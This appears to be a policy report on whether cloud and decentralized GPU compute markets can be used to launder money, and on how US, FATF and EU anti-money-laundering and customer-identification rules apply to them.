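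Like AWS credit, ACT is not transferable, so it can't circulate as a private currency. AWS credit expires and has no cash value, but according to Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, holders can keep ACT indefinitely or convert it at the current price back into AKT, which can circulate as a private currency.

Akash previously took a share of hosting payments and distributed it to people who had locked up AKT to help secure the blockchain. The March upgrade removed that fee, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, a summary of a report by the research company Messari. Under the new design, the proposed initial charge for converting AKT into credit was 0.25 percent. Renters also pay small transaction fees.

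The system may change again. In November 2026, AKT holders voted to leave Akash's own blockchain for Solana, a larger one (Daodu, *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, 2026). The vote authorized moving the token, but a separate decision must set when the marketplace switches (CoinMarketCap, *What is Akash Network (AKT)?*, 2026).

### Who can identify the renter

Akash's guides to deployments and providers describe no identity check on renters. The public ledger contains the renter's account address, the resources requested, the bids, the chosen provider, the price and the length of the lease. It does not contain the manifest, the file that specifies the job. When a renter changes a running job, the software adds a hash of the new specification to the ledger, so an investigator who later obtained the file could check it against the hash.

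The provider learns more about the renter. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* explains that the provider receives the manifest, which covers the renter's software and settings. The provider would normally also see the internet address from which the renter connected. This information puts it in the best position to notice misuse. But Akash has begun signing up owners of consumer GPUs, so some providers may soon be individuals with a graphics card at home, who are unlikely to have a fraud department.

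How much anyone knows about a renter's identity depends mostly on how the renter pays. Akash Network split its web interface in two in 2026. Console manages its users' wallets and bills their credit cards, while Console Air lets users control their own wallets. The bank that issued a card should know its holder, although the renter may be using somebody else's card, as Ho did. If the renter pays with AKT from an exchange, the exchange may have identified its customer. A renter who received the AKT from another private wallet may be unknown to everyone involved.

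At AWS, one company holds the customer's name, payment details and usage records. On Akash, an investigator might have to combine the public ledger with records from a provider and from an exchange or card company, possibly in three countries. This difference doesn't settle whether the marketplace itself has any legal duty to identify its users.

### The case for open access

Supporters of these markets see it as an advantage that anyone can buy or sell computing power without going through a gatekeeper. A talk on Akash at SoCal Linux Expo (2026) argued that public prices make the market fair, because buyers know what they are getting and suppliers know what their competitors charge.

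In *Decentralized Compute Networks*, a 2025 report funded by io.net, Carpinito recalls that start-ups in 2024 had to "audition" for GPUs at cloud companies, some of which demanded equity or a business justification. He writes that an Nvidia A100 cost about $0.75 an hour on decentralized markets, compared with $2.50 to $3.00 at AWS without a long-term commitment. At those prices, a start-up running four of them all month would pay about $2,100 instead of as much as $8,600.

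The saving may be smaller now. Akash's average price for an 80-gigabyte A100 is $1.67 an hour, which would bring the start-up's monthly bill to about $4,800.

A market could identify its customers and still let them rent idle machines at low prices. Identity checks are harder to reconcile with privacy and with access for people whom the large providers turn away. Overclock Labs acknowledged this tension in *Akash Weekly* (Horn), in a newsletter introducing a discussion with two former investigators, where it wrote that tools that protect privacy and freedom could also create new openings for criminals.

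Ratio1, a rival network, takes the opposite position and requires identity checks for the people who operate its machines. Its reason is that although AWS can suspend an account that hosts illegal content or launches attacks, it is unclear what happens after such abuse on the decentralized networks that *RATIO1* (Damian, Bleotiu and colleagues, 2025) examined. Ratio1 ties each operator's verified wallet to a license and each license to a machine, and a machine without a valid license will not start. The white paper compares the operators to franchisees and to ride-sharing drivers, who often have to pass background checks.

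Ratio1 is promoting its own product, but the criticism has some merit. An Akash provider can close a lease if it notices misuse, but the renter can then go to another provider, much as Parks moved to a new account whenever one was suspended.

However, checking operators does not identify renters. Ratio1's requirement could help trace a stolen machine or a dishonest supplier, but it would do little by itself about a customer who pays with stolen cryptocurrency. Other credentials also concern the supplier. Akash marks some providers as "audited" after a security review, and in April 2025 io.net achieved compliance with SOC 2, a standard for a company's security controls.

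### Fake machines and hijacked ones

Most known abuse of these networks has come from people posing as suppliers. A new network needs machines before it can attract renters, so many networks pay owners in tokens just for keeping a device online. This gives people a reason to fake machines or connect ones they don't own.

In April 2024, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to io.net to collect rewards, according to Ahmad Shadid, then its chief executive. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports his account of a "multi-day game of cat and mouse" to separate the fake devices from the real ones. For comparison, Carpinito writes that Nvidia planned to ship up to 2 million H100s around that time.

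io.net had already found a simple test for fakes, which IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News* describes. It sent heavy workloads to suspicious machines and banned those that couldn't complete them. A fake GPU can report any model number it likes, but it has no processor with which to do the work.

The number of active GPU connections then fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024). Not all of the lost connections were fake, because a security update had also cut off owners of real machines until they restarted and updated their software. The 1.8 million figure comes only from the company, which was then facing criticism that it had fewer usable GPUs than it advertised.

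In March 2024, Sysdig reported that an intruder had used a compromised AWS account to try to create about 6,000 nodes for Meson Network, which pays people in tokens for sharing bandwidth and storage. Sysdig estimated that the servers would cost the account's owner more than $2,000 a day. Meson's token did not yet have a market price, so that cost could not be compared with the intruder's earnings.

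In 2025 researchers at Darktrace and Cado Security described malware that earned rewards from Teneo, a network whose users share their internet connections to help collect public social media posts. The malware kept signaling that it was connected, which earned points that users could turn into tokens, even though it collected no posts.

These schemes produced new criminal income, or tried to, and the researchers did not describe anyone putting money from an earlier crime into the networks. The cost ratio can't be used to assess this kind of fraud because a fake GPU uses almost no computing.

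Paying only for completed work would prevent much of this fraud. Akash comes closer to doing this, because its providers earn rental income only when someone leases a machine, though a dishonest provider could still lease a machine from itself.

### Renting from oneself

Related-party dealing is the accounting term for business between parties under common control. It is often legitimate, but the price may not be real, because the same person controls both sides of the sale. On a compute market, someone with criminal money could in principle rent computing power from themselves and describe the payments as business income. This would be a version of the false invoice, with an independent marketplace appearing to confirm the sale.

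Moving money through rentals between related parties could be cheap. Akash's proposed 0.25 percent charge would take $250 from $100,000, a cost ratio of about 1.003 before tax, transaction fees, the cost of the machines and any loss on selling the tokens. If a marketplace kept 10 percent of each payment, the same $100,000 would produce $90,000, a ratio of 1.11. Removing Akash's old fee made honest rentals cheaper, and it would also have made rentals between related parties cheaper.

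The public ledger makes the idea less attractive. Unlike a hash rental, an Akash lease publicly links the renter's account to the provider's. Investigators who had already traced stolen coins to the renter could follow the lease to the provider, so the offender would gain an explanation for the money but would not hide its source.

An investigator could also look for a provider with only one customer, or for prices well above the market average. Payments from both accounts to the same exchange address would be suspicious too, though not proof.

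Large sums would be especially hard to explain. An H100 rented continuously for 30 days at Akash's average price would earn $1,966, so a provider that claimed $100,000 a month would need about 51 of them. In the first quarter of 2026, renters used an average of 84 GPUs across all of Akash, and total lease revenue averaged about $84,000 a month, less than this one provider would be claiming.

Smaller payments would be easier to overlook, and the ledger can't show whether a leased machine did useful work. Even proof that the same person controlled both accounts would not establish laundering. A company might rent its own machine to test the system. A new provider might rent its own to seem busier, because Akash advises renters to consider how many active leases a provider has and how long it has been operating. That could mislead customers without involving criminal money.

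Identity checks on operators, like Ratio1's, would give investigators the name of at least one party to the transaction. A bank or exchange could learn more by asking the provider who its customers were.

In the io.net, Meson and Teneo cases, the networks paid the rewards, and no renter paid a provider controlled by the same party. The concern about self-dealing therefore rests on the comparison with false invoicing, not on those cases.

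### How small the market is

Renters spent $3,154,814 on Akash in 2025, up from $1,384,554 in 2024, according to Akash Network. At the pace Chainalysis estimated, Chinese-language laundering networks would process the 2025 amount in about an hour and three-quarters.

Akash's more recent figures are mixed. Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, announced that total spending since the market began had passed $5 million. Messari figures reported by TokenPost show that lease revenue fell by 45 percent in the first quarter, from $460,510 to $253,250. The number of new leases rose by 27 percent to 43,540. Revenue came to about $6 per new lease, so many of them were probably small.

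BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company that sells services to blockchain developers, describes Akash's revenue as modest compared with that of Aethir, another network. But even a market with 100 times Akash's 2025 revenue would have taken in only about $315 million, or 0.4 percent of Chainalysis's estimate for all cryptocurrency laundering that year.

The trade in tokens is much larger than the trade in computing. All the AKT in circulation was worth about $130.7 million at the end of March 2026, more than 500 times the quarter's lease revenue. Someone could move criminal money by buying and selling AKT without renting a machine. That would be ordinary cryptocurrency laundering, and checks on exchanges would matter more than checks on renters.

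A small market could still be useful to a group like APT43, which steals modest sums and needs servers. The group could pay for servers directly in stolen cryptocurrency without laundering it first, and the ledger would keep a record of the payment.

### Claims on future hours

An unused GPU hour is lost, but a contract for an hour next January can keep some value until then. If the holder is allowed to sell the contract, it starts to resemble money.

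In November 2026, Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026) announced plans for forward contracts, which fix the price today for something the seller will deliver later. Developers and businesses would use them to secure GPU capacity in advance, and the contracts would end with actual use of the machines.

CME's planned futures, by contrast, would settle in cash. CME had intended to list them on October 5 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*), but in late October they were still under a US regulatory review due to run until November 9. The law firm Cahill argues in *The Basis of Intelligence* that a GPU-hour easily meets the legal definition of a commodity.

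Companies have good commercial reasons to want resale allowed. A company might reserve machines for a project that is later cancelled. A futures contract could protect the company against a rise in rental prices, but would not help it find another user for the machines. Jasper Zhang, chief executive of the computing company Hyperbolic, has therefore proposed a market in unused reservations, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026).

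The start-up Computable goes further by selling GPU-hours for particular weeks and promising to always quote a buyback price. Customers can turn unused hours into cash "the moment you hit sell", according to Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026).

If a customer spent $100,000 of stolen money on such hours and the seller bought them back for 5 percent less, the customer would have $95,000 from a legitimate company even though no machine had run. The cost ratio would be 1.05.

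The seller would have a record of both transactions, so the value would be easy to trace if the seller knew who the customer was. Tracing would be harder if customers could transfer the hours to one another before somebody cashed them in. Akash's ACT credits are non-transferable, which prevents this. Whether its forward contracts become more like money than ACT depends largely on whether buyers can resell them.

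These claims are also a risky place to keep money because the price of computing can change sharply. Computable warns in its advertising of another 40 percent jump in the cost of renting an H100. A fall of the same size would reduce the value of $100,000 of claims to $60,000.

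## The 2014 FinCEN ruling on rented computers

Whether these sellers must check their customers under US anti-money-laundering law depends mainly on whether they count as money transmitters. The closest thing to an official answer is FinCEN's letter of April 29, 2014, to the company that rented out mining machines.

The company had asked whether the rentals made it a money transmitter or an "administrator" of virtual currency, a business that issues a currency and can withdraw it from circulation. It was clearly not an administrator, because its customers mined currencies that other people ran, but whether it was a money transmitter was harder to decide.

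Under FinCEN's regulations, a business is a money transmitter only if it both accepts currency, funds "or other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and transmits it to another person or place. The rental company accepted money from its customers but kept it as rent, and it never handled the new coins.

FinCEN gave two reasons for its answer. Renting computers to third parties is "not an activity covered by FinCEN regulations", and an exemption covers anyone who only provides the "delivery, communication, or network data access services" that a money transmitter uses. A telephone company, for example, does not become a money transmitter because a remittance firm uses its lines. FinCEN applied the exemption to a harder case than the one before it, in which a customer mines coins to supply its own currency exchange. The exchange would have to register, but the rental would not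 "in and of itself" make the company renting out the computers a money transmitter.

The exemption doesn't apply to a customer who mines on their own account or trains an AI model, since such a customer is not a money transmitter. Ordinary cloud computing depends instead on FinCEN's flat statement that computer rental is not covered. This follows from the definition of a money transmitter, because a company that rents out computers and keeps the rent transmits nothing. But the statement concerns only rental, so a company that also handles its customers' coins can't rely on it.

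FinCEN based its ruling only on the company's own description and reserved the right to reach a different conclusion if the facts changed or proved incomplete. Because FinCEN published the ruling, other businesses in a similar position may rely on it under the agency's regulations. A general cloud provider rents out different machines but resembles the company in the relevant respects.

FinCEN's analysis did not depend on where customers got the money they paid in rent. Renting computers to a customer who paid entirely in stolen coins would still not make the company an MSB. But the company could not legally ignore the theft, because US money laundering statutes apply to anyone who knowingly deals in criminal proceeds.

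### Miners, pools and the 2019 guidance

Three months earlier, FinCEN had ruled on mining itself. A company that mined bitcoin asked whether it would become a money transmitter by spending the coins, selling them for ordinary money or passing them to its owner. FinCEN (2014) answered that the company would not, as long as it acted for its own purposes. A person's status depends on how they use the coins "and for whose benefit", however they obtained them. FinCEN warned that paying third parties at the request of a seller, creditor or owner could amount to money transmission.

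Under the two letters, neither side of a simple hash rental falls under the MSB rules, because the customer is a user of virtual currency and the company only rents out computers. The first business required to check the customer is often the exchange where the customer sells the new coins.

In May 2019 FinCEN issued guidance on virtual currency. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, it consolidated existing rules and rulings without creating new requirements. Under the guidance, a mining pool or cloud mining company that pays customers the coins they have earned is not transmitting money, because the payment is integral to the mining service. If the company also hosts wallets for those customers, it becomes a money transmitter.

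The guidance also covers applications that run on a blockchain. Someone who operates one to accept and transmit value can be a money transmitter, even though the software does the work automatically. Writing the software does not make someone a money transmitter, even if other people use it for financial transactions.

### Six ways of selling computing

These are the test's results under federal law for the main ways of selling computing. States also license money transmitters, under their own definitions.

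| Business model | Is the seller an MSB? | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-you-go cloud | No | Settled in substance by the 2014 rental ruling |
| Non-transferable promotional credit | No | Inference, but a safe one |
| Transferable prepaid credit | Probably, if balances can exceed $2,000 | Inference; unclear for smaller balances |
| Hash-rental marketplace that holds customers' coins | Yes, if it does substantial business in the United States | Settled by the 2019 guidance |
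| Decentralized market with on-chain escrow | Probably not, if nobody controls the escrow | Inference |
| Tradable claim on future GPU-hours | Probably, if holders can transfer it freely | Inference from a 2015 ruling on gold |

A pay-as-you-go provider delivers a service and then collects what it is owed, so it has even less to do with moving money than the company in the 2014 letter. The answer could change if the provider also collects payments for other companies' software, because it then accepts money from one party and passes it to another. An exemption for payments integral to a sale would probably still cover that activity.

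Promotional credit is even easier to classify, because the customer has paid nothing in and can't send the credit to anyone or redeem it for cash. FinCEN's prepaid access rules concern money that somebody has paid in advance, and promotional credit is a gift from the provider.

### When credit can change hands

If a provider sold credit that customers could transfer to one another, the credit would count as "closed loop", like an ordinary gift card, because holders could spend it only with a defined merchant or group of merchants. FinCEN excludes closed-loop products of up to $2,000 from its prepaid access rules, so the rules would cover a transferable $25,000 code but not a $1,500 one.

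A separate exemption covers prepaid products of up to $1,000 that work more widely, but only if customers can't use them abroad, transfer value to other users or reload them from a source other than a bank, according to FinCEN. Those conditions do not apply to small closed-loop credit. Such credit stays excluded even if holders can transfer value within the program, according to a legal note published by Mondaq. FinCEN adopted the exclusion despite concerns from law enforcement, reasoning that closed-loop products carry little laundering risk unless they give access to very large sums.

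A shop that sold six $2,000 codes to one buyer in a day would exceed the separate $10,000 limit for sellers. It can avoid becoming a money services business by adopting procedures that prevent such sales.

FinCEN's *Whether a Company that Provides Online Real-Time Deposit, Settlement, and Payment Services* (2014) considers a platform whose users paid money into accounts and then sent payments to one another. McDermott's *FinCEN Issues Administrative Rulings Clarifying the Definition of Money Transmitter* explains that FinCEN classed the company as a money transmitter and not as a provider of prepaid access. A cloud provider that let customers send each other credit would start to resemble that platform, especially if recipients could redeem the credit for cash. For small balances, the prepaid exclusion would support exempting the provider, while the 2014 ruling would support treating it as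 a money transmitter. FinCEN has published no ruling that settles the question for cloud credit.

Large advance payments are another gray area. A business customer might prepay $100,000 for next year's cloud use, well above the $2,000 ceiling, with no right to transfer the balance. This looks more like an ordinary deposit on a contract than a balance someone can spend with a card or code, and FinCEN does not appear to have treated such deposits as prepaid access.

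### Marketplaces that hold the payment

Unlike the 2014 company, the hash-rental marketplace holds coins for its customers. A buyer deposits coins, the marketplace pays the owners of the mining machines, and the buyer may leave a balance for later. Under the 2019 guidance on hosted wallets, this business is a money transmitter with all the duties of an MSB.

The label "cloud mining" therefore does not determine whether a marketplace has the duties of an MSB, and a marketplace could avoid them by sending payouts straight to wallets that its customers control. The MSB definition covers a company "wherever located" that does business wholly or substantially in the United States. A foreign marketplace with no American business would fall outside it, and a group like APT43 could use one.

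Akash's escrow is harder to classify. The nearest precedent is FinCEN's *Application of Money Services Business Regulations to a Company that Offers Escrow* (2014). The company in that ruling held a buyer's money in a separate bank account until the buyer had received and inspected the goods, then paid the seller. FinCEN decided that the company was not a money transmitter, because taking and releasing the money was a necessary part of managing the sale. The law firm Perkins Coie called this group of rulings particularly relevant to online marketplaces.

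FinCEN contrasted the escrow company with one it had considered in 2008, which passed customers' payments to merchants without revealing the customers' financial details. The 2008 company dealt with any willing consumer and merchant, and did nothing to arrange, monitor or verify their transactions. FinCEN concluded that the company merely offered a secure way to transmit money. An escrow service for computing would have a better claim to the exemption if it checked that the rented machine had run.

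On Akash, software holds the deposit. If no person can take or redirect the money, it is difficult to say who has accepted it. If a company could change the software on its own or freeze deposits, FinCEN could treat that company as the operator. The answer depends on the factual question of who controls the system.

Akash's card payments may be more likely than its escrow to count as money transmission. FinCEN has ruled that a business exchanging virtual currency is a money transmitter whether it matches customers' orders or trades from its own reserves. A company that charges a renter's card and buys tokens on the renter's behalf is doing something close to that. It could argue that buying the tokens is only a step in selling computing. But Overclock Labs does not own the machines, so it would also have to show that it provides a service of its own beyond handling the payment. No published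 ruling addresses this arrangement.

### Gold certificates and GPU-hours

The best guide for tradable GPU-hours is FinCEN (2015), a ruling on a company that dealt in gold and other precious metals. The company matched buyers and sellers, who paid each other directly. It also traded metals on its own account and stored metal for customers, giving them digital certificates that they could trade on the Bitcoin blockchain.

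The brokerage did not make the company a money transmitter, because the company never handled the buyers' money. FinCEN's rules also let a commodity dealer accept and transmit money to complete a genuine sale. But the certificates allowed a customer to transfer value to anyone, so FinCEN treated them as a virtual currency backed by a commodity, and the company that issued them as a money transmitter.

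A start-up that sells GPU-hours and buys them back from the same customer is making two-party sales, so on this reasoning it would probably not be a money transmitter, even though its customers could turn hours back into cash. If it let customers transfer hours to one another, it would look much more like the issuer of gold certificates. The reasoning therefore doesn't cover the buyback scheme in which a launderer loses only 5 percent, because that scheme needs no transfer between customers.

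FinCEN might reasonably decide that GPU-hours can't substitute for currency because, unlike gold, they expire. But under the 2019 guidance, it matters what the parties themselves treat as equivalent to money, and a claim on GPU-hours that is valid for months could change hands many times before it expired.

The MSB question would hardly matter for CME's planned futures, because brokers that handle commodity futures already have to identify their customers.

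### Developers who never hold customers' money

Congress has been considering the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would protect some developers of decentralized markets and divide oversight of crypto trading between the US securities and commodities regulators. *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary by the bill tracker Amendment, lists qualifying decentralized finance as exempt from some requirements. The version the House passed in July 2025 also provided that a blockchain developer with no control over users' assets would not count as a money transmitter.

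The bill is not law. The Senate failed to advance it on September 15, 2026, which PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) called a major setback for the industry. The procedural vote was 49 to 50, and the bill was still awaiting further action on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

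Developers face some risk under a criminal statute against unlicensed money transmitting. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, of conspiring to violate that statute. Storm's lawyers had argued that the developers never controlled users' coins, and Storm later asked the judge to set the verdict aside. Soon after the trial, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without criminal intent was not a crime. The statement is reassuring for developers of compute-market software, but prosecution policy is easier to reverse than a statute.

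The House language would do nothing for a hash-rental marketplace that keeps its customers' coins, because such a marketplace does control them.

### The FATF and EU definitions

FATF's international standard defines a virtual asset service provider as a business that does at least one of five things for others: exchanging virtual assets for ordinary money, exchanging one virtual asset for another, transferring them, keeping them safe or administering them, or providing financial services connected with an issuer's sale of them. Computer rental is not among these activities. In its 2021 guidance, FATF gave cloud data storage as an example of supporting infrastructure that does not by itself bring a company under the definition.

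A hash-rental marketplace that held coins would qualify, as it does in the United States. GPU-hour claims may not be virtual assets, which FATF defines as digital representations of value that people can trade or transfer digitally and can use for payment or investment. A freely tradable claim might well fit this definition, but cloud credit that nobody can transfer or sell does not. FATF is stricter than the House bill on decentralized markets. Under its guidance, people who keep control or "sufficient influence" over such a market may have to comply even if software handles every payment.

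The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which mostly applies from July 2027, covers businesses including banks, crypto-asset service providers, dealers in precious metals and, from 2029, professional football clubs, but not sellers of computing. A company that holds coins for mining customers could still be covered as a crypto-asset service provider, which must identify its customers and may not keep anonymous accounts. A companion directive also allows a member state to notify the European Commission and add other sectors it considers exposed to laundering, so a single government could bring in hash rental without new EU legislation.

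### Sanctions apply in any case

A US cloud provider may not serve anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list, or any company at least half owned by listed persons, whether or not FinCEN classifies the provider as a money services business. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even if the provider did not know who its customer was. In 2021 the German software company SAP agreed to pay the Treasury about $2.1 million over sales to Iran, including cloud services that customers' employees used there.

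In 2025 the Treasury also sanctioned several Russian hosting companies for helping criminals. It listed Zservers in February for supplying servers to affiliates of the ransomware gang LockBit, then Aeza Group in July and Media Land in November. None of these designations depended on whether the company was a money services business.

In May 2025, the Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, saying that it bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to the operators of fake investment sites. American victims had reported losing more than $200 million to sites linked to Funnull. Once the sanctions took effect, a US cloud company that sold Funnull another address would be breaking the law.

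But sanctions law mostly prohibits a result, and companies must work out how to avoid it. It does not require a cloud provider to collect a passport number or find out who owns a corporate customer. A provider that only compares sign-up names with the sanctions list will catch a customer who uses a listed name, but it may miss the same customer if they buy through a reseller.

### Should sellers of computing become MSBs?

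The argument for extending the rules starts with hash rental, which can replace stolen coins with newly mined ones. An exchange that made the same swap would have to register, and a launderer has little reason to care whether the new coins come from an exchange or from rented machines.

The Treasury could probably act without a new statute. FinCEN can add businesses to the list of financial institutions if it finds their activity "similar to, related to, or a substitute for" that of institutions already listed. Doing so would not contradict the 2014 ruling, which interpreted the regulations as they stood.

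Supporters can also point to businesses that have anti-money-laundering duties even though they sell goods. A dealer in precious metals counts as a financial institution if, in a year, it buys more than $50,000 of covered goods and takes in more than $50,000 from selling them. The law covers these dealers because criminals can store value in what they sell. A similar threshold for computing would exempt small sellers.

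Opponents argue that requiring cloud providers to check customers as money services businesses (MSBs) do is a category mistake, because the MSB rules govern businesses that move value for other people, whereas a cloud provider sells a service that the customer uses up. In most of the documented cases, the provider or one of its customers was the victim, and the provider never received the proceeds. Monitoring for suspicious payments would have been poorly suited to catching Parks, who made hardly any payments.

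The legal consequences could also be disproportionate for small providers. Federal rules set no minimum size for a money transmitter, and operating one without registering is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. If FinCEN declared computer rental to be money transmission, someone renting out a single graphics card on Akash would have to register, write a compliance program and arrange independent reviews. Renting one H100 for 31 days at Akash's average price would cost $2,031, enough to require a report if the payment looked suspicious.

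A threshold like the one for gold dealers would address the point about small sellers, but not the objection that computing gets used up. A gold dealer's customer has something that holds its value, while a customer who has rented a web server for a month has nothing to resell. That is a good reason to leave ordinary cloud companies out of the MSB category, but it doesn't apply to hash rental, because those customers end up with coins.

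FinCEN would still need evidence that the problem justified a rule, and the APT43 case alone is thin support. The agency is also moving toward less regulation. On October 5, 2026, FinCEN (2026) withdrew proposals that would have imposed duties on financial institutions for certain transactions involving mixers or wallets that customers control themselves, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda. The headline of Pape (2026) describes the mixer proposal as a "rule built to fight ransomware." It would be strange for FinCEN to regulate hash rental as a substitute for mixers so soon after dropping that proposal.

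A narrow extension would mainly need to cover the kind of business described in the 2014 letter, because FinCEN can already regulate marketplaces that hold coins and probably issuers of freely transferable claims. It could require these companies to screen incoming coins for links to known thefts and record which mining account each payment bought. It would not need to cover ordinary cloud providers, for which the US Commerce Department has proposed separate identity checks.

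## Identity checks for cloud customers: the US proposal and India's rule

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It was concerned about foreign hackers, who can rent servers in the United States, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators learn who rented the old ones. If the hackers rent through a foreign reseller, the company that owns the servers may have no name to give investigators.

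The proposal followed two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on January 19, 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's broad order on AI from October 2023, added checks by foreign resellers and reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) contains the proposal's full text. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that also administers export controls.

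### Which companies it would cover

The rule would apply to any US company or individual that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including US resellers. The definition covers virtual servers, whole machines and services that the provider partly manages for the customer. It also covers free trials. The department meant to include content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, but not companies that only register domain names. Foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies would not count as US providers.

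The definition covers only services that let customers run software they choose. Hash rental probably falls outside it. The business that FinCEN considered in 2014, for example, rented out machines that could only mine. The proposal would therefore probably leave out the kind of computing best suited to laundering money.

Decentralized markets fit the definition better. An American who rents out a graphics card on Akash offers processing power on which a stranger can run almost anything, so that person would seem to be an IaaS provider with the same basic duties as Amazon.

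### What a provider would have to find out

Each provider would have to write a customer identification program describing how it collects and checks customers' details. It would first establish whether a new customer, and everyone who owns or controls that customer, is a US person. If they all are, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account, which would give foreign hackers a reason to pose as Americans. The provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to check a customer's claim to be a US person, but the proposal leaves the method largely to the provider.

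The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address and telephone number, and the locations where they will use the service. It would also record how the customer pays, including any card number or cryptocurrency wallet address, and the IP address and time of each log-in to manage the account. The department left out national identification numbers because commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome.

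The proposal would require a cloud provider to identify and verify each individual who owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer or has substantial control over it. This requirement would be stricter than what FinCEN requires of a money services business (MSB).

Providers could verify customers through documents, other means or both, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The draft is unclear about timing. It would require verification before an account opens, but it would also require providers to set terms for customers who use an account while verification continues. The timing matters for free-trial abuse because a miner can use up a small allowance in a day or two.

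The provider would keep its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Once a year it would certify to the department that its program was up to date and report how many foreign customers it could not verify. It would also have to explain how it would stop people who failed the check from opening new accounts.

### Resellers, AI training and special measures

A US reseller could adopt its provider's program. Foreign resellers would need their own programs, and the US provider would be responsible for them. The provider would have to give the department a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request. If it knew a reseller had not fixed a failing program, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

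Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Within 15 days, they would have to report who the customer was, roughly how many calculations the training took, which chips it used and how the customer protected the finished model. The department left the size threshold for a later rule. In one of its examples, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in cloud credits. The US company must file a report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. The reports are meant to track what foreign companies are building, but the example is also a rare case of a regulator treating cloud credit as a way to transfer value across a border.

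The department could also impose "special measures", which would prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers in a particular country. It would need reasonable grounds to think that the person had a pattern of using US cloud services for cyberattacks, or that the country had a significant number of such people. A measure would last up to a year unless the department extended it. The draft gives providers at least 180 days to act, although the figure in the introduction to the same document is 30. Either period is much longer than the one day Parks took to replace a suspended account.

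### An exemption for watching behavior

A provider could get an exemption from the identification program by persuading the department that it had a good program for deterring abuse. It would have to list warning signs, look for them and respond to any it found. These could include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, or complaints from victims of identity theft. The department would also consider whether the provider cooperated with the police and shared data with other providers through a consortium.

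Some commenters opposed any exemptions, arguing that they would defeat the purpose of Order 13984. But a provider that earned this exemption might stop more abuse than one that only checked names. Sysdig, for example, found PurpleUrchin's accounts through the software the accounts were running. A consortium could also notice a customer whom one provider had suspended and another had just accepted.

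The exemption would not cover the reports on AI training, and the department could withdraw it at any time. It would be much easier to get for large providers with their own security teams than for a small hosting company.

### The cost estimate

The department estimated that the rule would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate is based on 25 companies and the high estimate on 1,837, of which 1,812 are telecommunications resellers. The department thought that most of these resellers probably did not resell cloud services.

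The department estimated that checking each new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39, and it assumed that each company would have between 100 and 1,000 such accounts a year. That number of accounts seems far too low for the largest providers. At its peak, PurpleUrchin's software alone opened 1,000 GitHub accounts in less than six hours. At $39 each, a provider with a million new foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million on checks, though software would presumably do most of the checking for much less.

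The fixed costs would burden small companies most. By the department's low estimates, a company would spend about $17,800 in the first year on reading the rule, writing a program, updating it once and certifying it, before checking any customers. For comparison, one H100 rented out all year at Akash's average price would bring in about $23,900.

The estimate counts staff time but leaves out foreign resellers' own costs and any business US companies might lose. The department's figure for the government's costs contains a mistake. Two officials each spending ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, would cost $1,023,000, not the $409,200 stated. The department said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

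### The objections

The department received 21 comments on an early notice in 2021 and answered them in the 2024 proposal. A second round of comments closed on April 29, 2024. The department would normally answer those when it issues a final rule, so its published replies cover only the earlier round.

Privacy was a concern in both rounds. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet hosting companies, expressed "grave concerns" about harm to companies, to users who value the privacy of sensitive information, and to national security. A provider's file on a foreign customer would show who the customer was, how they paid and when they logged in. A leak of that file could endanger a dissident who hosts a website on American servers to keep it out of a government's reach. The department responded with a requirement that providers restrict access to the records and protect them, for example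 with encryption. It also maintained that collecting the records would be consistent with privacy laws such as the European Union's, but gave little detail.

In response to concerns about cost, the department said that each company could fit its program to its size and risks. It refused to exempt small companies as a group, because attackers could then use them. That reasoning is sound if attackers choose the providers with the weakest identity checks, but refusing the exemption leaves the smallest companies with the highest cost per customer.

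Commenters also warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. The department said it would weigh any competitive harm before imposing a measure. Its decision to leave out foreign subsidiaries limits the harm to US companies, but it may also let foreign customers avoid the checks by signing up with a US company's subsidiary abroad, unless the subsidiary is reselling its parent's service.

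The most serious objection is that the checks would not work. Some commenters said in 2021 that malicious hackers were clever enough to avoid them. The think tank ITIF agreed with the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

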